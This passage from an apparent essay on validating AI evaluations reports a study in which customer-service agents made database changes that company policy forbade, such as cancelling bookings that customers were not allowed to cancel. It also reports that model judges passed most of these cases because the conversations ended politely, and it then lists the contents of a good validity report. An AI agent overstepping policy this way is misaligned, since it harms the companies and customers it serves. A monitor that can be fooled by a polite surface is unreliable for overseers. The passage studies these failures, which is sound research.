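These studies also tend not to define success. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had agents handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop in 2,160 simulated conversations, then scored each conversation in several ways. These included the benchmark's own method, which compares the final state of the company's database with a stored correct answer, and a model judge that read the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when asked twice, but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. The agents'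 success rate was 53 per cent under the benchmark's method and 96 per cent according to the judge.

Two people then gave 120 of the conversations three separate labels: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed company policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow customers to cancel. These conversations ended politely, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the text it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. When given the policy document, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

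Im also tried a simple rule that compares whether a request called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule caught all 11 cases where the agent made a change the task did not call for, but it was bound to, because that is how those cases were defined. It cannot detect when an agent makes the right kind of change with the wrong details, which accounted for most of the bad decisions it missed.

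None of the four methods matched the human labels on policy better than a rule that calls every conversation compliant. The human labels were also unreliable. The two labelers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.31 even after they met to clarify the criterion, and one of them was the paper's author. These results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the methods on policy. A company reporting a "success rate" has to say which of the three things it means, because a method that is good at measuring one may be poor at measuring another.

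### What a validity report should contain

A useful report lets a reader who wants to use the scores see which step is likely to fail them. It could be a few pages long, and would include:

- The claim about what the score means, the decision it will inform, and the people or cases it covers. It should also list tempting uses that the evidence does not support. Gan does this by stating that the audit of tasks does not validate the analysis of employment.
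- How the researchers chose the cases and the judges, what the judges could see, and whether they scored independently. If judges discussed their scores, the report should give their agreement before the discussion.
- Agreement in a form that suits the use, including differences in strictness if the level of the score matters. Caban proposes a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about releasing a system. Raising the bar with the stakes is sensible, but the exact figures are conventions.
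- For each step from the score to the decision, the evidence found, the assumption still untested, and the rival explanation that worries the researchers most. Predictions made in advance belong here, including those that failed.
- The likely cost of each kind of error, the expected effects of using the scores, and the name of whoever will check for them.
- A separate verdict for each use, with the result that would overturn it.
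- The exact version of the instrument. For a model judge, this means the model, its instructions and how many cases it scored at once. Gan published these details for the main scores but did not record which versions of two other models checked them, so nobody can now repeat that check exactly.
- When the evidence needs renewing. A new language, a different group of patients or an updated model judge would each be a reason to test the scores again.
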